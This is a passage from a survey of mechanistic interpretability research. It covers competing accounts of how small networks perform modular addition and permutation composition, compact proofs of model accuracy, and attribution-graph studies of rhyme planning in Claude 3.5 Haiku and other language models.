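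In their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of this kind, and the network picks the number that all the groups share. They call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. They also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 0.4. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with that modulus used three to five.

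This account covers more networks than the earlier ones, including some with up to four layers, and the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically in the experiments. It is also harder to refute, because any neuron that follows a wave satisfies the theorem about approximate cosets, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence for that part therefore shows only that the neurons follow waves. The preference for frequencies that divide the modulus is a better test, because the Clock and Pizza formulas give no reason to expect it.

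### Two algorithms or one?

Several of the same researchers later argued that Clock and Pizza are not different algorithms. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) describes modular addition as a map between shapes. Each input is a point on a circle, and the possible pairs of points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The answers also form a circle, so every network has to map the torus to the circle. The networks differ only in the intermediate shapes they pass through. Pizza flattens the torus into a disc of midpoints, while Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, reaches the circle before the neurons act.

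Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each network, they examined the values going into the neurons of one frequency, before negative values became zero. Two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in both networks, and the points formed the same disc, so the Clock network was using midpoints too. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. Only a design that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of adding them, kept the whole torus.

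They conclude that Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Their theorem alone does not establish this, because it assumes that the value going into each neuron is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, which already excludes the products that Clock needs at that point. The evidence for the conclusion is how well real neurons fit this assumption. The fit is imperfect because some neurons in ordinary-attention networks also receive a wave in *a* + *b*, so attention does a little of the multiplication.

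Their own measurements also show a difference between the two designs. They recalculated gradient symmetry for every combination of inputs and answer and compared the two designs statistically. The gap between fixed and ordinary attention was 0.775, which they label a "very strong difference" in their table, although they call the two designs very close in the text. For the measure based on *a* − *b*, the gap was only 0.21. Ordinary-attention networks varied widely on both measures, and some were indistinguishable from fixed-attention ones.

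Part of the dispute is about where the multiplication happens. Nanda and colleagues had said that the attention heads and neurons together produce the waves in *a* + *b*, without working out exactly how. Zhong and colleagues' version of Clock puts the multiplication in the attention. The disc in the published Clock network is evidence against Zhong and colleagues' claim but compatible with Nanda and colleagues' claim.

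A study of Nanda's own network supports this reading. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, changed one input slightly in every direction and measured the effect on the neurons' contribution to the logits at each frequency. Exact multiplication would turn a tiny circle of inputs into a tiny circle of outputs. The network typically turned it into an ellipse 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as it was wide. Pizza would give a ratio of 2, because it doubles a midpoint's angle but keeps its distance from the centre. The result shows that the network's "Clock" is not exact multiplication, but it doesn't identify the algorithm, because many other maps would give similar ratios. The amount of distortion had almost no relation to the network's margin for the correct answer.

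Whether such differences make two algorithms depends on what "algorithm" means. McCracken and colleagues use the word for the strategy of a whole network, and point out that earlier researchers used it for what the neurons of a single frequency do. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) separate the "algorithm" from the "circuit", meaning the way neurons carry it out. By changing how training adjusts the weights, they got the same Fourier computation from circuits with effective sizes of about 154 and 254 neurons. They count that as one algorithm, but would still count Pizza as another. Later papers have not settled on a usage. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, cites Clock and Pizza as proof that one task can have several solutions, but also cites the approximate Chinese remainder account as unifying them.

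Every revision so far has kept the waves, so the first reading of Nanda's network was stated in usable variables. It was incomplete because it left out how the neurons combine the waves. Networks with circular embeddings need not all combine them in the same way.

An interchange intervention could help settle the narrower question of what reaches the neurons. With a modulus of 7, the pairs (0, 1) and (3, 5) have the same sum, but their midpoints lie on opposite sides of the centre, 0.90 and 0.62 away from it. A researcher could run the network on one pair but replace the values entering the neurons at one frequency with those from the other pair. If attention has already added the angles, the replacement will change nothing. If the neurons receive midpoints, the logits will change, but the answer should stay the same, so the usual accuracy score would not show the difference.

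If the swap left ordinary-attention networks unchanged but not fixed-attention networks, that would be strong evidence for two algorithms, as would a clear gap between two groups of networks as attention increases. The case for a single algorithm would be stronger if one adjustable quantity, such as how closely each neuron's phases for *a* and *b* match, predicted which pairs a network gets wrong when only one circle remains. At present, the sharp switch that Zhong and colleagues found favours two algorithms, while the shared disc and the wide spread among ordinary-attention networks favour a single family. The single-family view does not yet explain why, with one circle left, the published Pizza network fails at particular values of *a* − *b* and the published Clock network does not.

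## Why did three teams read three algorithms from the same kind of network?

In the Clock and Pizza dispute, researchers agreed that the waves were there but disagreed about how networks combine them. The disagreement went further on a closely related task, where three teams studied networks of the same design and published three different algorithms.

In this task, the network receives two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects and has to name the single permutation that has the same effect as the first followed by the second. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. The order matters, unlike in addition. For example, swapping the objects in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3 moves the object that started in place 1 to place 3, but doing the swaps in the other order moves it to place 2.

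The network is simpler than the transformer that Nanda took apart, because it has no attention. It has one set of embeddings for the first permutation and another for the second. Each of its 128 neurons then calculates

max(0, L(first permutation) + R(second permutation))

where L and R are that neuron's own lists of 120 numbers. Output weights turn the neurons' activations into 120 logits. All three teams trained their networks on 40% of the pairs. As in modular addition, the networks memorised these pairs first and got the others right only much later.

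### Groups, cosets and representations

The permutations form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the same set. One element leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and (*ab*)*c* always equals *a*(*bc*). The six permutations of three objects form a small group, as do the numbers 0 to 6 under addition modulo 7.

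A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. Two of the six permutations of three objects leave the object in place 1 where it is. One does nothing, and the other swaps the objects in places 2 and 3. Combining these two never produces any other permutation, so they form a subgroup.

Applying the same extra permutation after every element of a subgroup gives a coset. If the extra permutation swaps places 1 and 2, the coset contains the two permutations that move the object from place 1 to place 2. If it swaps places 1 and 3, the coset contains the two that move that object to place 3. The cosets sort the six permutations into three pairs, according to where the object from place 1 goes. Applying the extra permutation first instead sorts them by which object ends up in place 1. Addition modulo a prime number, such as 7 or 113, has no subgroups except 0 alone and the whole group, so it has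 no useful cosets.

A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. In modular addition, the matrices can be rotations of a circle. For permutations of three objects, we can label the corners of an equilateral triangle with the objects. Each permutation is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes. This representation is irreducible, meaning it does not split into representations on smaller spaces.

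The permutations of five objects have seven irreducible representations. The "sign" representation assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The "standard" representation, the equivalent of the triangle, uses 4 × 4 matrices that move five evenly spaced points around in four-dimensional space.

### Multiplying matrices

The first account came from Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Two of the three had worked on the modular addition network, and they followed that study closely. They noticed that the Fourier algorithm is a special case of a method that works for any group. Write *ab* for the combined permutation, *c*⁻¹ for the inverse of *c*, and ρ(*a*) for the matrix that a representation assigns to *a*. The method has three steps:

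1. The embeddings supply ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. The neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights multiply this by ρ(*c*⁻¹) and take the trace, the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal.

If *c* is the correct answer, the product in step 3 is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and no other matrix in the representation has a larger trace. For the triangle, the identity has a trace of 2, a reflection has a trace of 0 and a rotation has a trace of −1. For modular addition, the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is twice the Clock score.

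Chughtai and colleagues looked for each step in a trained network and found a good deal of support. The embeddings could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17, which are the 16 entries of the standard matrices and the one entry of the sign matrices. The traces for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with the traces reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that matched the standard ρ(*ab*) raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing. Networks trained on six other groups, including two versions of modular addition, gave similar results.

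The weak point was step 2. For the sign representation, the team could show in full how the neurons multiply. The signs of *a* and *b* are each +1 or −1, and seven neurons supply the terms of

|sign(*a*) + sign(*b*)| − |sign(*a*) − sign(*b*)| = 2 × sign(*a*) × sign(*b*)

Later teams agreed with this part of the account. Chughtai and colleagues gave no such analysis for the 4 × 4 matrices. They expected these neurons to work in a similar way, and suggested that the network might use an efficient method for multiplying matrices, such as Strassen's. They also gave a formula for multiplying numbers that are each −1, 0 or 1, but it requires every neuron to subtract a constant, and they had built their network without such constants.

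The evidence that the neurons contain ρ(*ab*) was also weaker than it looks. The entries of ρ(*ab*) explained only 11.3% of the variance of the neurons that dealt with the standard representation. The team recovered the matrices almost perfectly from that part of the activations, but only after discarding everything that such matrices cannot describe. Any network that gets the answers right must have activations that vary with *ab*, and if its weights contain only one or two representations, that variation can take only certain forms. A network that never multiplied matrices could therefore pass the same test.

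Modular addition was a natural place to look for a candidate algorithm, but it could not have led researchers to the next one, which uses cosets. The best-studied network adds modulo 113, and because 113 is prime, there are no nontrivial cosets to find.

### A neuron with a few values

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. They worked with representations for the first half of their investigation, and they too saw that each neuron's weights used very few of them. They could not interpret this until they looked at the neurons' raw inputs.

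They made a histogram of L for a single neuron, which has one value for each of the 120 permutations. Instead of spreading out, the values gathered at a few points. Each point corresponded to a coset of a particular subgroup of 20 permutations. (If the places are numbered 0 to 4, these are the permutations that send place *x* to *ux* + *v* modulo 5.) To find out how common this was, they scored every neuron against every subgroup, of which there are 156 for five objects:

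score = (sum of the variances within each coset) ÷ (variance over all permutations)

The score is 0 if the neuron has exactly one value per coset. For the neuron in the histogram, the score fell from 2.96 after 100,000 training steps to less than 0.00001 after 130,000. More than 99.2% of the neurons across all the networks scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those scored below a millionth.

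Chughtai and colleagues had seen a hint of this. When they plotted their embeddings in two dimensions, the points clustered into cosets of a subgroup of 12 permutations. But the subgroup changed from run to run, and the plotting method is partly random, so they wrote that it was hard to say whether the clusters were meaningful.

One neuron shows how cosets can help with the task. Let *k* be the place to which the first permutation moves the object from place 1. Let *j* be the place from which the second permutation moves an object to place 5. Each splits the 120 permutations into five cosets of 24. Stander and colleagues give an example in which the neuron's inputs are:

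| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, if *k* is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| R, if *j* is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum L + R is always 2(*j* − *k*), so it is 0 exactly when *j* = *k*. In that case, the object that started in place 1 ends in place 5, because the second permutation moves it there from where the first one left it. If *k* = 2 and *j* = 4, for example, the sum is 4 and the neuron is active, which shows that the object does not end in place 5.

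An inactive neuron does not show whether the object goes from place 1 to place 5. If *k* = 4 and *j* = 2, the object does not reach place 5, but the sum is −4, which the neuron replaces with 0. Of the 25 combinations of *k* and *j*, ten give a positive sum, ten a negative sum and five a sum of 0. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active in the ten negative cases, so both neurons are inactive only when the object goes from place 1 to place 5.

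Each active neuron's output weights then favour every answer except those that send that object to that place. Together, the 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place rule out every permutation but one.

Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks do not multiply matrices, apart from the 1 × 1 matrices of the sign representation. They pointed out that neurons tied to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81, while neurons tied to different but closely related subgroups had a correlation of almost exactly 0. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this. They also found that neurons for one subgroup used one representation in some networks and another in others, but behaved the same way. Under the matrix account, these would be different circuits.

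### Why the logits fitted both accounts

The strongest evidence for matrix multiplication had been the match between the logits and the traces. Stander and colleagues showed that a network that counts shared cosets would produce a similar match.

For the standard representation, the reason takes only a few lines. Written as a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones, a permutation has a 1 on the diagonal for each object it leaves in place, so its trace is the number of such objects. The standard representation leaves out one dimension, which no permutation changes, so its trace is that number minus 1. Now take the right answer *ab* and undo a possible answer *c*. The objects that end up where they started are those that *ab* and *c* send to the same place. Hence

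trace = (number of objects that *ab* and *c* send to the same place) − 1

Each such object is a coset that *ab* and *c* share. A network could therefore rule out answers by cosets, without using any matrices, and still produce logits that correlate with the traces. The correlation was good evidence that the network's logits depend on how close an answer is to correct, but it could not show how the network computes them.

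### Five numbers that 25 neurons share

The third team agreed with both sets of observations but not with either algorithm. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. In every network, each neuron used a single representation, and its inputs were nearly constant on cosets.

They objected that the coset account is not specific enough. Many lists of values cancel when *j* = *k*, and some would make a poor network. For instance, if two of the values were almost equal, L + R would also be close to 0 for some wrong combinations. The account doesn't specify a neuron's exact output weights, only that they are lower for the answers the neuron counts against. It also ignores a large constant that these networks add to each logit.

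The team started from the representations again, but asked which combination of matrix entries each neuron used. They wrote each neuron's weights as three small matrices, one for each input and one for the output. Based on Yip and colleagues' work on modular addition, they guessed how the output matrix would depend on the other two, and the guess was correct. They then found that each of the three matrices was built from just two vectors. One vector was nearly the same for all the neurons that used a given representation, and the others fell into a few tight clusters. When the team applied the representation's matrices to the cluster centres, the centres changed places.

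Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for a set of vectors that the representation permutes. The corners of the triangle are a ρ-set for three objects, and the five evenly spaced points are the ρ-set for the standard representation of five objects. The team extracted a tetrahedron from the weights of networks trained on permutations of four objects, and an icosahedron from the weights of networks trained on the even permutations of five.

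The shared vector is a direction in the same space. Each of the five points has a position along that direction, which gives a list of five numbers, *h*₁ to *h*₅, one for each place. There is a neuron for every combination of a starting place *i* and a final place *m*. If the first permutation moves the object from place *i* to place *k*, and the second moves the object in place *j* to place *m*, that neuron's activation is

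max(0, *h*ₖ − *h*ⱼ)

and it lowers the logit of every answer that sends *i* to *m*, compared with the other answers. The neuron in the table above is the case where *i* is 1, *m* is 5 and the list is 4, 2, 0, −2, −4. What the coset account lacked is that all 25 neurons use the same list, for both of their inputs.

This is enough to work out why the network gets the right answer. The penalty for an answer is the sum of five activations, one for each object. For the right answer, *k* = *j* for every object, so the penalty is 0. A wrong answer amounts to mixing up the objects in the places they occupy between the two permutations. If it mixes up the objects in places 2 and 4, the penalty is

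max(0, 2 − (−2)) + max(0, −2 − 2) = 4

If the five numbers are all different, every wrong answer has at least one positive term. The smallest penalty here is 2, for mixing up two neighbouring places. The two input permutations don't affect this minimum, because they only change which objects are in those places.

Both earlier patterns follow from this structure. A neuron's first input depends only on *k*, so it is constant on a coset. It is also a position along a direction in the space on which one representation acts, so it uses only the entries of that representation's matrices. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any list of weights with both properties must come from a ρ-set. The other two accounts combined therefore describe a single list of weights as fully as theirs does. Their account adds a description of how the inputs, outputs and different neurons fit together.

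It also explains why the networks Chughtai and colleagues trained learned the standard representation far more often over 50 runs than another representation with matrices of the same size, a difference that had puzzled the researchers. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the standard representation needs 25 neurons and the other needs 100. The largest representation would need 400, more than three times as many as the network has, and no run learned it. But some runs did learn a representation that would need 144, which is also more than the network has, so a network can presumably manage with part of a circuit.

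The matrix account and the ρ-set account also predict different logits. If the logits were traces, all answers that mix up exactly two objects would score the same. With the list above, the penalty for such an answer ranges from 2 to 8, depending on which places it mixes up. This may be part of why the traces left 15% of the variance in the logits unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues had treated that remainder as unimportant because removing it did not raise the loss.

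The earlier coset account was true but incomplete, since Wu and colleagues could keep all its observations and add to them. The earlier matrix account had useful variables but the wrong operation. Its first step was nearly right, because the weights consist of matrix entries. The multiplication in its second step was inferred from modular addition, and nobody had observed the neurons doing it.

### Interventions that also worked on the wrong network

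Stander and colleagues had not relied on histograms alone. They wrote that observation was not enough to confirm an account, and designed interventions to test theirs on all 128 networks. The coset account makes several predictions:

- Exchanging the embeddings for the first and second permutations should ruin the network, because L and R distinguish different cosets.
- Reversing the sign of both L and R should do no harm, because values that cancelled before will still cancel. Reversing only one of them should be disastrous.
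- Replacing max(0, *x*) with the absolute value |*x*| should help, because each neuron would then be active for negative sums too.
- Adding random noise with an average of +1 to the neurons' inputs should do more damage than noise with an average of −1, because it makes neurons active when they should be at 0.

All of these predictions came true. The third was the most striking, because we wouldn't normally expect changing the function a network's neurons apply to improve the network. Stander and colleagues called it "a very strange property" that the matrix account does not predict. But that account didn't explain the neurons' layer, so it gave no basis for predicting whether the change would help or hurt.

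Wu and colleagues then ran the same interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, these networks have no cosets to use, so the account cannot be true of them. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Change | Five objects: accuracy | Five objects: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 | 99.55% | 0.071 |
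| Exchange the embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 0.000002 | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the sign of L only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Use the absolute value | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.78 |

The modular addition networks started with a higher loss because they were trained for less time, but every change had an effect in the same direction.

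Some of these results would follow from almost any algorithm. The order of two permutations matters, so exchanging the embeddings is bound to cause mistakes. The improvement with absolute values also has a more general explanation. Each neuron's activation is max(0, *x*) = *x*/2 + |*x*|/2. In the ρ-set circuit, the *x*/2 parts cancel when the network adds up the penalty for an answer, because each of the five numbers appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the |*x*|/2 parts remain, so using |*x*| as the activation roughly doubles the logits. This makes the network's predictions more confident, which lowers the loss if they were already right.

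A defender of the coset account could reply that networks trained on a prime modulus use the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues described. But Stander and colleagues had proposed exact cosets, and their interventions could not distinguish exact cosets from approximate ones.

The interventions did test the account, since any of its predictions could have failed, but they didn't test it against a rival that predicted something else. Wu and colleagues draw the same distinction in their discussion, where they say that interventions might give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for one. They also point out that an intervention does not measure how much simpler an explanation is than the network.

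### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues evaluated their own account with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). It is based on the idea that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input.

The proof is a computer program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a percentage. The network's true accuracy must never be lower than this percentage, even if the explanation is false. A program that always returns 0% meets this requirement but is useless. A program that runs the network on every input returns the exact accuracy, but it takes a long time and uses no understanding of how the network works. A good explanation should let the program get close to the true accuracy in much less time. The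 program has to assume that any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover reduces accuracy as much as it possibly could.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Checking all of the almost 17 million possible inputs took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used the network's division into three separate pathways took about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that used more of their explanation took about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70.2%.

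The guarantees got weaker because the explanation was not exact. Each part of the network differed slightly from its description, in ways that looked like noise. These errors mostly have little effect in practice, but a proof must allow for the possibility that they all add up in the worst possible way, and that total grows quickly from one part of the network to the next. Some of the shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

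For the permutation networks, the program works as follows:

1. It builds an ideal copy of the network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the smallest lead that the right answer has over any other answer in this copy.
3. For each pair of permutations, it calculates a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the copy's.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must get these right.

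For example, if the lead were 10 and the limit 7, no combination of errors could make a wrong answer rank first. If the limit were 12, the network might still be right, but the program could not count that pair.

The ρ-set account saves time in step 2. Because the right answer has the same lead for every pair of permutations, the program runs the ideal copy only once instead of 14,400 times. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, not counting the time needed to find the explanation, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. The researchers ran the clustering step several times for each network and kept the version that gave the best guarantee. This is valid because a false explanation cannot raise the guaranteed percentage above the true accuracy.

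| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% |
| Coset account | 0% |
| ρ-set account, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| ρ-set account, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues found two common problems among the failures. In some networks, the neurons did not all share one direction, so there was no single list of five numbers. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poor solution. Other networks lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. The researchers speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as networks for modular addition approximate an integral.

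The 91.7% figure calls for caution because the team identified the networks that fit the account by looking for reasons the guarantee had failed. The two averages imply that the other 45 networks contributed almost nothing. A more cautious claim is that the account yields a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The account fits a smaller share of networks elsewhere, about half of those trained on permutations of four objects and 22% of those trained on the even permutations of five. By contrast, all the networks showed the two patterns that the earlier teams had found.

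The coset account may still have value despite this result. Its ideal copy did favour the right answers, but by less than the possible error. Part of that error came from the constants in the logits, which are not part of the account, but the guarantee was still 0% when the team trained networks without them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to translate an informal explanation into a program, and that some of the worst-case assumptions in their translation may have been harsher than necessary. They consider a high guarantee strong evidence for an explanation, but they do not consider a low one strong evidence against it. They concluded the reverse about interventions, and they regard the two methods as complementary.

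The low guarantees were also useful because the team learned from the failed proofs that they did not understand many of their own networks. They could not tell this from the loss, the accuracy, or the patterns in individual neurons.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) opens with this case as an example of two explanations that both appeared valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms. Jaburi also worked on the ρ-set account. The paper compares several ways of explaining networks using criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy, simplicity and whether one explanation covers many observations. Compact proofs do well because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. Research on circuits tends to neglect what different circuits have in common because it treats each one separately.

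They add that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger networks. Even in a network with one hidden layer, the possible errors were large enough to reduce about half the guarantees to zero, and errors can accumulate across the dozens of layers in a language model.

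## What has open-ended search found in models too large to read by hand?

Stander and colleagues could make a histogram for any neuron because each of their networks had only 128. A language model has far more, and most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Reading neurons one at a time therefore reveals little. Researchers who want to search such a model without a fixed hypothesis often begin by training a second network to find units that are easier to interpret.

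Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed the best-known version of this approach. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

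### How an attribution graph is made

The researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, known as a cross-layer transcoder. Its units are called features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one:

- feature activations at layer *m* = *f*( *E*ₘ × residual stream at layer *m* )
- imitated MLP output at layer *n* = sum over all layers *m* up to *n* of *D*ₘₙ × (feature activations at layer *m*)

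Training sets the matrices *E* and *D*, and *f* replaces any value below a threshold with zero. Training minimises the gap between the real and imitated outputs, plus a penalty for having many active features. The penalty favours features that are rarely active, which are more likely to stand for one recognisable thing. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

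Replacing a model's MLP layers with the transcoder produces a rough copy called a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the copy's top prediction matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, they correct the copy by adding an error term at each layer and token for whatever the features missed, and by reusing the original model's attention patterns on that prompt. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output, but only because the error terms make up the difference.

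With the attention patterns fixed, contributions between features simply add up. A source feature *s* contributes

contribution of *s* to *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

and the input to *t* is the sum of all its contributions, including those from error terms. If one feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.5, together they contribute 1.5.

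Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the researchers prune the graph, keeping the features with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Then someone labels each remaining feature by reading text on which it is active, and groups features that do the same job. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the first letter matters here, so the researchers treat them as one.

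The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the last step tests it by suppressing or adding groups of features in that model. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph shows "Dallas" features contributing to "Texas" features, which contribute to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention, except that the search found both the variable and its location.

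### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have planned, choosing the final word first and writing towards it.

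The researchers expected Haiku to improvise, because language models are trained to predict one token at a time. They "initially hypothesized" a circuit in which features for the rhyme and features for the meaning would combine at the last word to favour "rabbit". When they traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found important parts of it at the newline, the token that separates the two lines. Features for the sound of "it" contributed to features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Those features then contributed to "say rabbit" features at the end of the line.

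Several interventions supported this reading:

- The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, trying each token in turn. The change affected the final word only at the newline.
- A second graph, traced back from "like", showed the "rabbit" features contributing to features for comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" made Haiku lead up to "habit" instead, in lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".
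- In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" and let Haiku write the whole line. It ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems studied. Either the transcoder lacked features for the planned words in the other poems, or the Haiku model does not always plan.

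The researchers had wrongly expected Haiku to improvise the final word of the line, but they had also considered that it might plan the word in advance. The open-ended search helped because they didn't have to decide beforehand where to look. A test designed around improvisation could easily have missed the plan. For instance, suppressing the "say rabbit" features at the last token should change the final word whether Haiku chose it there or a line earlier.

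### Planning, or looking back for the rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that outsiders cannot reproduce them. Their method needs no transcoder. They averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the averages to the activations at a single token. They tried this on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The second lines took on the new rhyme about as often as the models normally rhymed, except in a few of the weakest models.

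They also tested whether the models write the middle of a line to fit its ending. They gave each model second lines it had written, without the first line or the final word, and asked it to supply the missing final word. Every model chose the intended rhyme more often than chance.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used attribution graphs to study planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a representation as planning only if it causes the model to write a particular later word (forward planning) and also shapes the words leading up to it so that the later word fits (backward planning). In one short test, the model should complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", where the choice of "an" depends on the next word. The 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. Its features for "accountant"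 were active before it wrote the article, and suppressing such features made "an" less likely.

The same models mostly handled couplets differently. Features for the rhyming sound were active at the end of the first line, but the model then wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending directed attention back to the first line and retrieved the sound. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the stored sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. But the steered lines did not prepare for the new rhyme, since a model was just as likely to reach it from the line it had originally written.

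Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the plan at the newline in four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, and did not find it. When he added a rhyme word there, the models usually wrote it as the first word of the next line (703 of 720 times with one transcoder), but this had no clear effect on the rhyme at the end. Because the open transcoders might lack the right features, Jacopin also copied the newline's entire state between two poems that differed only in their rhyme word. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying. He calls this a boundary condition, not a refutation, since Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger.

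These results conflict less than they appear to. Maar and colleagues often steered at the last word of the first line, which carries the rhyme. If a model retrieves the sound from that word when it produces the rhyme, as Qwen-3 does, then changing the stored sound will change the rhyme even though the model had not yet picked a word when it was steered. Jacopin's copying left that word unchanged, so such a model would still retrieve the original sound. The fill-in test of Maar and colleagues is harder to explain this way and remains evidence for some planning in small models.

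A model that stores a sound and retrieves it later is not clearly improvising or planning. A researcher who considered only those two explanations could count any successful intervention on the first line as planning. The evidence for planning is stronger in Haiku because its "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like", well before the end of the line.

Jacopin also argues that the results of such interventions depend heavily on choices that papers rarely report. In one model, adding one feature for a rhyme raised the word's probability 3.5-fold, while adding another feature for the same rhyme raised it 33,860-fold, though still to less than 1%. The original study gives no numerical steering strength for its poetry experiment.

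Lindsey and colleagues described their cases as existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample", so they did not claim that every model plans, or that Haiku always does. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making the graphs on open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later published replications and extensions with researchers from five organisations.

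### Where to break a line

In text with a fixed width, such as old emails or computer code, a model has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. In one example, lines can hold 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so Haiku starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, a space and "tin" bring the total to only 46, and Haiku continues on the same line. Haiku receives tokens, not letters, so its input doesn't directly show how much room is left.

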